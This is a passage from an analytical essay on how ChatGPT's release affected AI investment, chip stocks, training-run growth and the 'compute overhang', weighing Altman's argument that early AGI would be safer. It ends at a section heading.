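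*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studied more recent models and found smaller effects. It measured a company's exposure by how closely its shares follow growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models. From 2024 to 2026, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7 per cent in the five days around major releases by leading developers. After the usual adjustments, the gap fell to 0.9 per cent and was only weakly significant. Exposed companies also did better by 0.34 per cent a week outside the release weeks, so investors evidently learned about AI from much more than launches.

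All this is good evidence that ChatGPT's release changed what investors expected of some companies relative to others. The timing fits the release more clearly than the timing of hyperscaler capex does. But a higher share price for IBM or Intuit isn't spending on data centres, and investors can expect a company to save money with AI without expecting a shortage of chips.

### Nvidia and the suppliers of AI

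Nvidia was the obvious share to buy for anyone who foresaw a data-centre boom, but its price suggests that by the end of 2022 investors hadn't yet concluded that ChatGPT would transform the company's sales. The price rose in the first two weeks but ended the year at about $146, down from about $156 the day before ChatGPT's release. The whole market slipped over the same weeks, so the fall doesn't mean that investors thought ChatGPT was bad for Nvidia.

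Investors changed their minds in the new year, as demand for chips surprised them. Nvidia's shares roughly doubled between January and 24 May 2023, then rose another 24 per cent the next day in response to the company's revenue forecast. A jump of that size means the forecast was much better than investors had expected, even after months of excitement about chatbots.

UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market* put Nvidia's gain since ChatGPT's release at 150 per cent and Meta's at 142 per cent. It also noted that investors had at first seen Alphabet as a possible loser from generative AI, which fits the alarm inside Google. Meta's gain is harder to attribute to AI. Its shares rose 23 per cent on 2 February 2023, the day after it reported better sales than expected, announced a large share buyback and lowered its capex forecast, with plans to build fewer data centres.

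The release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 shows that the same event can affect users and suppliers of AI differently. R1 was a Chinese reasoning model with freely available weights and a very low reported training cost. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that American companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2 per cent relative to those with low exposure, which is consistent with AI becoming cheaper for them to adopt. But Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, because investors thought that developers would need fewer chips. A gain for companies that use AI is therefore poor evidence of what investors expect for data centres.

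*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares DeepSeek R1's release with Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The comparison illustrates two problems that also affect studies of ChatGPT.

The first is that share prices can react late. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on its popularity had circulated. A researcher who looked only at the first three days would have missed one of the largest falls in Nvidia's history. Investors reacted to Kimi K3 almost at once, but ChatGPT's effects could have been delayed, as R1's were.

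The second problem is that other news could also have moved share prices. Both releases fell in an earnings season, and the window for Kimi K3 also overlapped with a general revaluation of chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Nvidia fell by 4.6 per cent in that window, while Zhipu AI, a Chinese rival of Moonshot, fell by 35.1 per cent. Taboga doesn't treat any of these numbers as the effect of a release. He points out that the effect could even have been larger than the measured fall, since good news elsewhere could have offset part of it.

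Investors can also be wrong about future spending. Nvidia's share price fell in January 2025, but the hyperscalers raised their capex sharply that year, and Taboga reports that demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1.

### Did money move into generative AI from other fields?

Venture capital is closer to actual spending than share prices are, because a startup can use the money to rent computing. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), tracks private investment in AI companies using data from the firm Quid. The totals below and the 2025 figure for generative AI come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The earlier generative AI figures come from *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), which put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024, 18.7 per cent more than in 2023 and over 8.5 times as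 much as in 2022. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | All private AI investment | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | – |
| 2022 | 113.0 | about 4 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | about 29 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 33.9 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 170.9 |

In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, funding for generative AI rose by about $25 billion while total AI funding fell by almost $9 billion. Funding for all other AI companies must therefore have dropped by about $33 billion, or 30 per cent. The hyperscalers also moved money towards AI that year, within flat or shrinking budgets.

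Some of the apparent shift in funding from older kinds of AI to generative AI may not be real. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025) warns that Quid identifies generative AI companies from keywords and industry tags, and so may misclassify some. In 2023 startups had a strong incentive to describe themselves as generative AI companies. Higher interest rates might also have reduced funding for older kinds of AI even without ChatGPT, in which case investors weren't moving that money to generative AI.

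A few very large deals also distort the yearly figures. If Quid counts Microsoft's entire $10 billion investment in OpenAI under 2023, that deal accounts for about 40 per cent of the increase in generative AI funding, and the companies were negotiating it before ChatGPT came out. Funding would still have more than quadrupled without it, which is probably the best evidence in these data that ChatGPT's release, together with GPT-4, changed where investors put their money.

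Total private investment in AI took longer to recover. In 2024 it passed its 2021 level by 4 per cent, but American consumer prices had risen by about 16 per cent in between, so in real terms private investors put less into AI in 2024 than in 2021, the last year of near-zero interest rates. A broader measure in the 2026 report, which adds mergers, minority stakes and public offerings, fell from $253 billion in 2022 to $201 billion in 2023 and didn't pass its 2021 peak until 2025.

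Growth was much faster in 2025, when private investment more than doubled and generative AI companies received almost half of it. The table exaggerates how fast their share grew. Its figures imply that generative AI funding rose by about 400%, but the 2026 report gives the increase as "more than 200%", probably because Stanford has revised the 2024 figure upwards. Much of the new money went to a handful of companies. Investors made 28 deals of more than $1 billion, up from 15 the year before, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round.

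## Why was early release supposed to reduce the compute overhang?

In February 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman argued that reaching AGI sooner would probably be safer, partly because it would leave "less of a compute overhang". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. If Altman was right, the rush that followed ChatGPT may have reduced a danger, but it also led companies to buy many more of the chips that make up an overhang.

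### The older idea of a hardware overhang

People who study the risks of AI were discussing overhangs long before ChatGPT. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum about AI and rationality, describes a situation where new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently than before. Its example is a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. A factor of about 1,000 came from better hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. The entry cites *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012), a review of the arguments that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI.

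If someone found an equally large improvement for AGI, the program might need only a small part of the world's hardware, and its owners could copy it onto much of the rest. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, therefore defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware for many powerful AI systems already exists when developers finish the software. If developers instead finish the software while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for some time.

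This definition dates from a time when nobody knew whether software or hardware would be ready first. Developers later made large language models more capable by training them with more compute, so people began to use "overhang" to mean how much larger the biggest training run could quickly become.

Days after Altman's essay, Stein-Perlman complained in *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) that the term had no agreed meaning. When he asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition was useless, and whether it applies does depend entirely on how good one assumes the algorithms are. He suggested that people either define the term each time or use it to mean how much the largest training runs could quickly grow.

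### What Altman argued

Altman made the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on OpenAI's website. He sorted possible futures by how soon AGI arrives and how fast AI then improves. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. An early arrival would leave a smaller compute overhang, which would make a slow takeoff more likely. A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems and adapt.

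He didn't spell out the steps, but the argument seems to need four premises:

- Compute becomes cheaper and more plentiful whatever AI developers do.
- A late breakthrough therefore meets more compute than an early one.
- Developers who make progress early use compute as it appears, so less is left over.
- Gradual progress is safer than a sudden jump.

Altman's sentence about the overhang concerns how long AGI takes to arrive and doesn't mention products. The essay defends releasing products separately, as part of iterative deployment. OpenAI hoped that releasing weaker systems first would give governments time to respond and avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right".

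The overhang argument supports releasing ChatGPT only if the release would bring AGI closer, and would do so mainly by getting developers to use existing chips rather than by getting companies to build more. Altman published the essay after the release, so it isn't evidence that anyone at OpenAI had this argument in mind the previous November.

OpenAI didn't need to release anything to use more chips. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) points out that a developer who stops deploying models can still train them and learn how to make stronger ones. ChatGPT ran on a model OpenAI had already trained, so releasing it didn't require a larger training run. The release could lead to larger runs only indirectly, by attracting customers and investors whose money would pay for them, but that money could also pay for new chips.

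OpenAI was also worried about moving too fast. The essay lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could lead the company to change its approach to deployment. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave the risk of accelerating AI timelines as one reason the company had spent months on safety work before launching the model. This is hard to reconcile with the view that shorter timelines are safer, unless the company thought some ways of shortening them were much worse than others.

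### Two measures of overhang

Whether a release reduces the overhang depends on which meaning one uses. The newer meaning is about training:

training overhang = largest training run that existing hardware could support ÷ largest training run anyone has made

The older meaning is about running finished models:

copy overhang = all existing hardware ÷ hardware needed to run one copy of a new model

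A large training overhang means a developer could suddenly train a much bigger model. A large copy overhang means a great many copies of a new model could start work soon after its training ends. The copy overhang includes chips that are already busy, because their owners can switch them to the new model.

The table uses invented numbers to compare the same date in two worlds, one with a product release some years earlier and one without. Every training run in the table lasts equally long.

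| | Without the release | With the release |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in existence | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Chips used in the largest training run | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Training overhang | 50 | 10 |
| Chips needed per copy of a new model | 10 | 10 |
| Copy overhang | 20,000 | 50,000 |

The release has made training runs grow faster than the stock of chips. This has lowered the training overhang, so a developer could increase the largest run only tenfold instead of fiftyfold. But the stock of chips has grown too, so two and a half times as many copies of a new model could run on it.

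Altman's argument, however, is about the overhang when AGI arrives, and AGI would arrive on different dates in the two worlds. Suppose it arrives on the date in the table in the world with the release, and four years later in the world without it. If the stock of chips in the world without the release doubles every two years, it reaches 800,000 by then, enough for 80,000 copies. The release would then have lowered the overhang from 80,000 copies to 50,000. If the release had brought AGI forward by only two years, the world without it would have had enough chips for 40,000 copies when AGI arrived, so the release would have raised the overhang.

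In general, a release raises the copy overhang if it multiplies the stock of chips by more than the stock would have grown during the time saved. Here the release multiplies the stock by 2.5, which is more than the doubling expected over two years without it, but less than the quadrupling expected over four. Better algorithms may strengthen Altman's case, because a model that arrives later may need fewer chips per copy.

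Any large training run creates a big copy overhang, because training a model takes far more chips than running it. A commenter on AI Impacts' post guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and could run it on eight. By that guess, the training chips alone could run 1,250 copies, and each copy could answer many users at once.

A rough formula shows how quickly the numbers grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights in the model and D the number of tokens in its training text. Running the model takes about 2 × N operations per token. If training lasts T seconds and each copy handles r tokens a second, the training chips can run this many copies:

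copies = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ (2Nr) = 3D ÷ (rT)

If a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens of text over 100 days and each copy runs at ten tokens a second, the training hardware could run about 350,000 copies at once. The real number would be lower because chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, but more training text would raise it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) estimates that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of copies.

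AI Impacts noted in reply to a comment that a single training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the model's weights being able to run it many times over. This problem remains even if the capability arrives earlier.

### Would the chips have existed anyway?

The argument depends most on the premise that compute grows regardless of what AI developers do. This was fairly reasonable for most of the history of computing, when people bought chips for games, phones and scientific work. Nvidia itself focused on games long before it turned to AI. Engineers would have kept improving chips even if OpenAI had never released a chatbot.

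The best discussion of this premise comes from the debate about pausing AI development, in which opponents of a pause often say that chips would pile up during it and AI would leap forward when it ended. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post written in August 2023, replies that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, factories and research, and that fewer people would enter the field, so AI would not fully catch up with where it would have been without the pause. If this is right, a product that speeds up AI development should lead companies to build more chips.

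Commenters under the post objected that chips would improve anyway. One noted that Nvidia's 4090 was four times as good as its 3090 at running models, so three more such improvements during a three-year pause would give 64 times as much compute for the same money. The commenter concluded that the largest training run could grow by a factor of about 32,000 if algorithms improved as much as chips and budgets doubled every year.

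But the 3090 and 4090 came out about two years apart, not one. At that pace, compute per dollar would grow only about eightfold in three years, and the same method would give a total factor of about 500, which would still be an alarming jump. However, two of the three factors, algorithms and budgets, depend heavily on how much people are willing to spend on AI.

Another objection was that companies would keep buying chips during a pause to run the models they already had. This is probably true, but it weakens Altman's argument, because those purchases depend on people using AI products, and a successful release attracts users. In May 2023, Nvidia attributed its sharply higher sales forecast to demand for generative AI.

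The copy overhang depends on both the quality and the number of chips, and the premise is more plausible for quality than for number. Nvidia designs each generation years ahead, so ChatGPT can't have done much to improve the chips it sold in 2023. But customers decide how many chips to order, and they can change their orders within months.

### Would a late breakthrough find more compute, and would early progress use it up?

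Suppose AGI needs a new idea that nobody finds for many years. Companies would keep adding chips for other purposes, and whoever found the idea could use a great many of them at once. Altman's argument works well in this case, since fewer chips would be available if the idea were found sooner.

If developers can reach AGI by making existing kinds of models larger, it arrives when someone has enough chips. Building chips faster would then bring AGI sooner, but wouldn't reduce the stock of chips that exists when it arrives. A very early arrival could even mean a larger training overhang. If developers had reached AGI in 2024, large technology companies could still have spent much more on a training run, so the next one could have been much bigger. Altman may therefore have meant the copy overhang, or something else.

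A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suggested that by "overhang" he meant how much the first AGI could improve its own algorithms without more compute. The commenter thought shorter timelines clearly make this kind of overhang smaller. But if AGI arrives sooner, researchers will have had less time to improve its algorithms, so the AGI could have more improvements left to find.

The claim that early progress uses up compute is plausible for the training overhang, because each larger run narrows the gap to the largest run possible. How much danger this removes depends on whether developers could otherwise have closed that gap in one jump. AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, developers immediately catch up to where they would have been without it, and in the other they resume at their old speed from where they stopped.

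AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between, partly because developers learn from each training run. A team would do better on a 10²⁸ FLOP run if it had completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. If so, spare compute is less dangerous than its amount alone suggests, and using it up through early progress prevents less harm.

Early progress does not reduce the copy overhang. A chip that answers questions for ChatGPT now can run a more powerful model later, so it counts toward the overhang as much as an idle chip does.

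### Is a slower takeoff worth the lost time?

Scott Alexander accepted much of the case for gradual progress but doubted that hurrying was a good way to get it. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's “Planning For AGI And Beyond”* (2023), he wrote that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", using up the years researchers have left to learn to control superhuman AI. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected they had overreacted, but if they were right, researchers had eight years left instead of twenty.

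Alexander also pointed out that OpenAI wasn't acting on its own argument for gradual change. A company that wanted society to adapt would release a model, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February, and he expected GPT-4 within a few months.

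Alexander hadn't asked OpenAI for its reasoning, so he tried to reconstruct it. In his version of the compute argument, one AI has an IQ of 200 and a later one has an IQ of 1,000. Researchers could study the weaker AI and perhaps get its help with safety work, so they should want as much time as possible before the stronger one appears. If researchers have already found the most efficient algorithms, the weaker AI can improve only by getting more computers, which takes time and attracts attention. If they haven't, it might find those algorithms itself and become far more intelligent on the hardware it already has.

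This is a better argument than the one in Altman's essay, because it would hold even if AI progress led companies to build chips. But it supports doing research more than releasing products. It also depends on compute growing "slowly and conspicuously". Alexander's example was a company that had just spent $100 million on computers and would need a while to gather $1 billion. Yet Microsoft had announced its $10 billion investment in OpenAI about five weeks before he wrote this, so the growth was conspicuous but not especially slow.

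Even if the argument works, hurrying gives up a lot of time now for a little more time later. Alexander wrote that this is worthwhile only if hurrying does gain time later, if that time is much more valuable, and if companies and governments then use it well. He doubted all three. DeepMind had believed it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then believed the same, but several competitors had comparable language models within a few months of its own. The safety researchers he had spoken to already had plenty to learn from existing models. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on.

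The failure to keep a lead is stronger evidence against his essay's separate argument for racing to stay ahead of less careful developers than against the argument about compute. The researchers' view bears more directly on both arguments, though it comes from an unspecified number of conversations.

Few people in this debate deny that time close to AGI is worth more than time long before it. AI Impacts agrees, because researchers will by then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of the danger. People disagree about how much early time to give up for more time near the end. If a month near the end is worth three months now, a release that brings AGI forward by a year has to lengthen the takeoff by at least four months to make up for the lost time.

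*Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that an overhang shortens the takeoff only if developers can use it up quickly. If the takeoff would have lasted about two years anyway, and developers needed two years to use the spare compute, the overhang would not shorten it. The author doubted that developers could use a large overhang within months, given how many other things they would need besides chips.

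### Altman's chip plans

In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argued that more compute would make the transition to AGI more dangerous, according to Altman's own reasoning from a year earlier.

In the online discussion, one defender of the plan suggested that advancing all technology makes takeoff slower, because it leaves fewer opportunities for the first AGI to exploit suddenly. A critic answered with two thought experiments. If the next century of scientific and economic progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and the takeoff would take a day. If everyone went to sleep for twenty years, AGI would arrive twenty years later, but the takeoff would be no faster.

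So hastening AI can speed up takeoff, and delaying AI doesn't necessarily do so, because the effect depends on which inputs people add. If chips are the main constraint on AI, advancing everything except chips can slow takeoff, and building more chips is the worst way to hasten AI. The defender then admitted that they had perhaps got carried away.

Another participant, who worked on AI chips, gave a better defence. Idle chips are dangerous, like a store of explosives, because someone could use them all at once. If each new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers see how each slightly larger model fails before they build the next, so they are less likely to be surprised. AI chips are also specialized, so those built for today's language models might not be able to run a very different kind of AI.

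Feedback is a good reason to prefer a low training overhang, and it applies to products as well as chips. Millions of ChatGPT users have found faults that OpenAI's testers missed. But feedback doesn't reduce the number of copies of a new model that could be run. Specialization doesn't reduce it much either, because chips designed for language models are ideal for running the next one. The critic added that chip factories can switch to other designs, and that a larger industry makes every kind of chip cheaper.

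When the critic pressed the point, the reply was that Altman's plan would indeed make takeoff faster, but not necessarily too fast for people to respond. This is a much weaker claim than the one in Altman's essay. The objection applies to ChatGPT's release only to the extent that the release caused companies to build chips they wouldn't otherwise have built.

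## Did the release enlarge the overhang?

Between 2022 and 2025, the largest known training run grew about 25-fold, while the stock of AI chips grew roughly 14-fold. The training overhang therefore probably shrank after ChatGPT's release, while the copy overhang grew much larger. It's harder to say how much of either change the release caused, because the stock of Nvidia chips had grown just as fast in the three years before.

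### The stock of AI chips

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. A chip that can perform twice as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Epoch AI has estimated the combined computing power of Nvidia's AI chips for each quarter up to the end of 2024. The table shows those estimates divided by the H100's rated speed, about 990 trillion operations a second.

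| End of year | H100 equivalents (Nvidia only) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55,000 | 2.1× |
| 2020 | 140,000 | 2.5× |
| 2021 | 340,000 | 2.4× |
| 2022 | 860,000 | 2.6× |
| 2023 | 1.4 million | 1.7× |
| 2024 | 3.9 million | 2.7× |

Growth was slowest in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The stock of chips grew that year by about 580,000 H100 equivalents, net of retired chips, only slightly more than the 530,000 of 2022.

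Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows a sharper rise in 2023 than the older estimates do. It reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. The two accounts are partly compatible, because quarterly sales can rise quickly from a low start without adding much to the stock until the end of the year. But they still don't match, because in the older estimates the stock grew less than twice as much in the last quarter of 2023 as in the same quarter of 2022.

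The H100 explains part of the surge. It performs about three times as many operations a second as the A100, the chip it replaced, so a customer who bought the same number of chips as before would have received about three times the computing power. Nvidia had announced the H100 in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

Estimates for 2025 cover the other large manufacturers too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of that year, three times as many as a year earlier. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were already running in data centres. These numbers are rough. Most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the institute's first published total, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was only a little over 15 million.

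Nvidia's share, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), is a little over 60 per cent, or about 12 million H100 equivalents. That is 14 times the 2022 figure. The stock of Nvidia chips had grown 16-fold in the three years before ChatGPT's release.

Some published growth rates are much higher. The same article says capacity has grown by 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Steve Newman's essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) says the supply has increased a thousandfold since the start of 2022. These figures probably come from a running total of sales that starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other manufacturers, so it omits chips sold earlier. Nvidia's customers alone had about 340,000 H100 equivalents at the start of 2022, so the increase by the end of 2025 was at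 most about sixtyfold.

### The largest training run

GPT-4 is the right starting point for measuring the training overhang, because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, three months before releasing ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest known training run since then produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

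From mid-2022 to mid-2025, the stock of Nvidia chips grew about 13-fold, from 540,000 H100 equivalents to roughly 7 million (interpolated from the totals for the ends of 2024 and 2025). If the whole stock had been used to train a single model for 95 days, about as long as GPT-4's training took, at a third of the chips' rated speed, the training run could have been about 70 times as large as GPT-4's in 2022 and about 37 times as large as Grok 4's in 2025. By this measure, the training overhang fell by about half.

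The overhang probably fell. Dividing every manufacturer's chips in 2025 by Nvidia's alone in 2022 gives about 22-fold growth, which overstates the increase but is still below 25-fold. The estimates for the runs are weaker because developers rarely publish the numbers needed to calculate them. Epoch AI labels some of its estimates low-precision or speculative. If Grok 4 took half as much compute as estimated, the overhang hardly changed.

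Longer training runs complicate the comparison. Epoch AI finds that developers' training time for their largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, or 2.7-fold over three years. If Grok 4 followed that average, its training needed about nine times as much computing power at any moment as GPT-4's, while the stock of chips grew 13-fold. The largest run would have occupied a smaller share of the world's chips in 2025 than in 2022. A developer willing to wait as long as xAI did could have made a bigger jump than the figure of 37 suggests.

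Nobody could gather all the world's Nvidia chips for one training run, so it also helps to look at single sites and companies. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the time the original took. The site could have trained a single model with nearly three times Grok 4's compute. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site in November 2026, has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents and could train a model with roughly eight times Grok 4's compute.

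OpenAI could probably have made a similar jump without buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. It also estimates that OpenAI split its compute that year about evenly between research and serving users. With the research half, OpenAI could have trained a model with about five times Grok 4's compute in a single 95-day run, though it would have had to link several sites.

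There are no comparable estimates for the closed models of 2026. If the training compute of the largest run kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run completed by November 2026 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what Colossus 2 could do in 95 days, and there was little spare capacity at any single site. But the trend may not have held. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less compute for the main stage of GPT-5's training than for its predecessor's, partly because even the richest companies have to wait for data centres.

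### Did training runs start growing faster?

If ChatGPT's release led developers to train much larger models than they otherwise would have, the largest training runs should lie above the earlier trend. Epoch AI tested its trend by starting from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and multiplying by four or five for each later year. The table adds PaLM and Grok 4 to that calculation. PaLM's figure is six times the product of its 540 billion weights and 780 billion training tokens.

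| Model | Public from | Estimated FLOP | Predicted at 4× a year | Predicted at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ |

Google and OpenAI trained PaLM and GPT-4 before the release, so these models can't be used to measure its effect. Gemini Ultra and Grok 4 came afterwards, and both are within the predicted range.

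Epoch AI also compared a single steady trend in training compute with versions that allowed a break. For notable language models, one version put the break in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. But this version fitted worse than the steady trend after a penalty for its extra parameters, and the plausible dates for the break ran from January 2018 to November 2023. Training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year from February 2022 to May 2024, but the period is so short and the data so noisy that the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8. The rate could therefore have doubled without the test detecting it.

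A steady trend could mean that the release had little effect on training. It could also mean that the release kept the trend going, because exponential growth requires ever more money. According to *Trends in AI*, the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, or more than 40-fold in three years. OpenAI's spending grew about that fast, from a projected $416 million on computing and data in 2022 to a reported $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025.

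The second explanation is more convincing for the later runs. A large company can pay tens of millions of dollars for a training run out of its research budget, as Google did for PaLM, but OpenAI couldn't have spent $16 billion a year without customers or investors who expected many more customers. But the trend had lasted twelve years before ChatGPT, and developers had found the money each time. They might have found it again, for example from businesses that wanted coding tools.

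Developers may have used up the easiest part of the training overhang years before ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest models grew more slowly after about 2018. It suggests, though not confidently, that researchers had been running small experiments on a small part of the available hardware and could scale up quickly just by using more of it, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large clusters built for the purpose.

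### How many copies could the chips run?

Comparing the copy overhang across years requires keeping the model fixed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) did this with Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights. It calculated how much text the model could produce on Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Blackwell, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

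The calculation divides each answer into two stages. The chips first process the whole prompt at once, which mainly requires arithmetic. They then produce the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation for each token, so memory speed usually sets the limit. The researchers compared these predictions with 111 test runs on real hardware and found that the chips achieved about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. After that correction, the Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on prompt length.

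Epoch AI assumed that every user receives at least 35 tokens a second. If one copy means one such stream of text, dividing the total tokens per second by 35 gives the number of copies that could work at once. The last two columns scale that number by computing power to all AI chips in 2025 and to Nvidia's chips in 2022.

| Length of prompt | Blackwell chips, end of 2025 | All AI chips, end of 2025 | Nvidia chips, end of 2022 |
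|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 570 million | 1.4 billion | 61 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 170 million | 430 million | 18 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 14 million | 36 million | 1.5 million |

The scaled numbers are too high, because older chips produce less text at the same rated speed and some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 weren't yet running. The 23-fold growth between the last two columns compares all manufacturers with Nvidia alone. Counting only Nvidia's chips in both years, the growth is about 14-fold. A developer that controlled all of Nvidia's chips when OpenAI released ChatGPT could have run over a million copies of a model that needed as much computing as Kimi K2.6.

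The copy overhang kept growing in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's computing capacity grew by 2.6 times in a year and its capacity to run agents by 4.6 times. Agents have long prompts, so they benefit especially from faster memory. Better algorithms add to this growth, since a newer model can often do the same work with less computing.

### From overhang to crunch

Newman's essay describes ChatGPT as having tapped an overhang that other industries had built up. Before its release, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. Chip factories could switch between designs, vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work took place on computers. AI companies could therefore grow very quickly once they had customers, much as the web had spread over existing telephone lines and computers in the 1990s.

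By 2026 much of this slack was gone. Agents used far more computing than chatbots, and AI companies tightened their usage limits. The rent for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, began to rise steeply. Newman cites a forecast that AI would take most of the world's production of computer memory in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on expanding capacity, and that customers still wanted more.

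If this account is right, the release reduced something that Altman could reasonably have called an overhang. If chatbots had stayed in the laboratory until 2030 and someone had then found a way to build AGI, few AI chips would have existed at first, but the factories could have switched to making them within a year or two. In 2026, by contrast, a developer who wanted many more chips had to wait for new factories, which take years to build, and this makes a sudden increase in the total stock less likely.

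But the slack was mostly in the factories. Useful AI chips were not idle in 2022, since Meta had run short of them for its video recommendations and OpenAI ran out within weeks of the release. Switching the factories to AI chips was also harder than the essay implies. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, advanced packaging and memory limited AI chip output in 2025, and most video game chips need neither that packaging nor that kind of memory.

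The main objection is that a chip shortage doesn't protect against the copy overhang, because companies can switch busy chips to a new model. This is easiest within a single company, and OpenAI does it routinely when it replaces an old model with a new one. At the end of 2025 it was using something like 870,000 H100 equivalents to serve its users, enough for about 18 million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 with prompts of 25,000 tokens.

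Companies can also rent each other's chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents that xAI had built for its own models. That is at most about $50,000 a year for each H100 equivalent. At that price and with the numbers above, a copy that works around the clock costs about $2,300 a year with medium-length prompts and $28,000 with very long ones. The developer of a model that could replace a skilled employee would easily outbid companies that use their chips for chatbots or advertising.

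There would be plenty of chips to bid for. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Contracts and the work of adapting software to different chips would slow the transfer. But a shortage mainly raises chip prices, and it encourages manufacturers to build more.

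A shortage does more to limit training, because a developer who wants to train a much larger model has to take chips away from paying customers. A company would therefore choose to train a smaller model than its chips physically allow. OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute also rose in 2025, because its compute grew about fourfold while the total tripled. By the end of the year it was using 10 to 15 per cent of the chips in operation. The more of the total a developer already uses, the less it can grow without new chips. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years.

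### How much of the growth to attribute to the release

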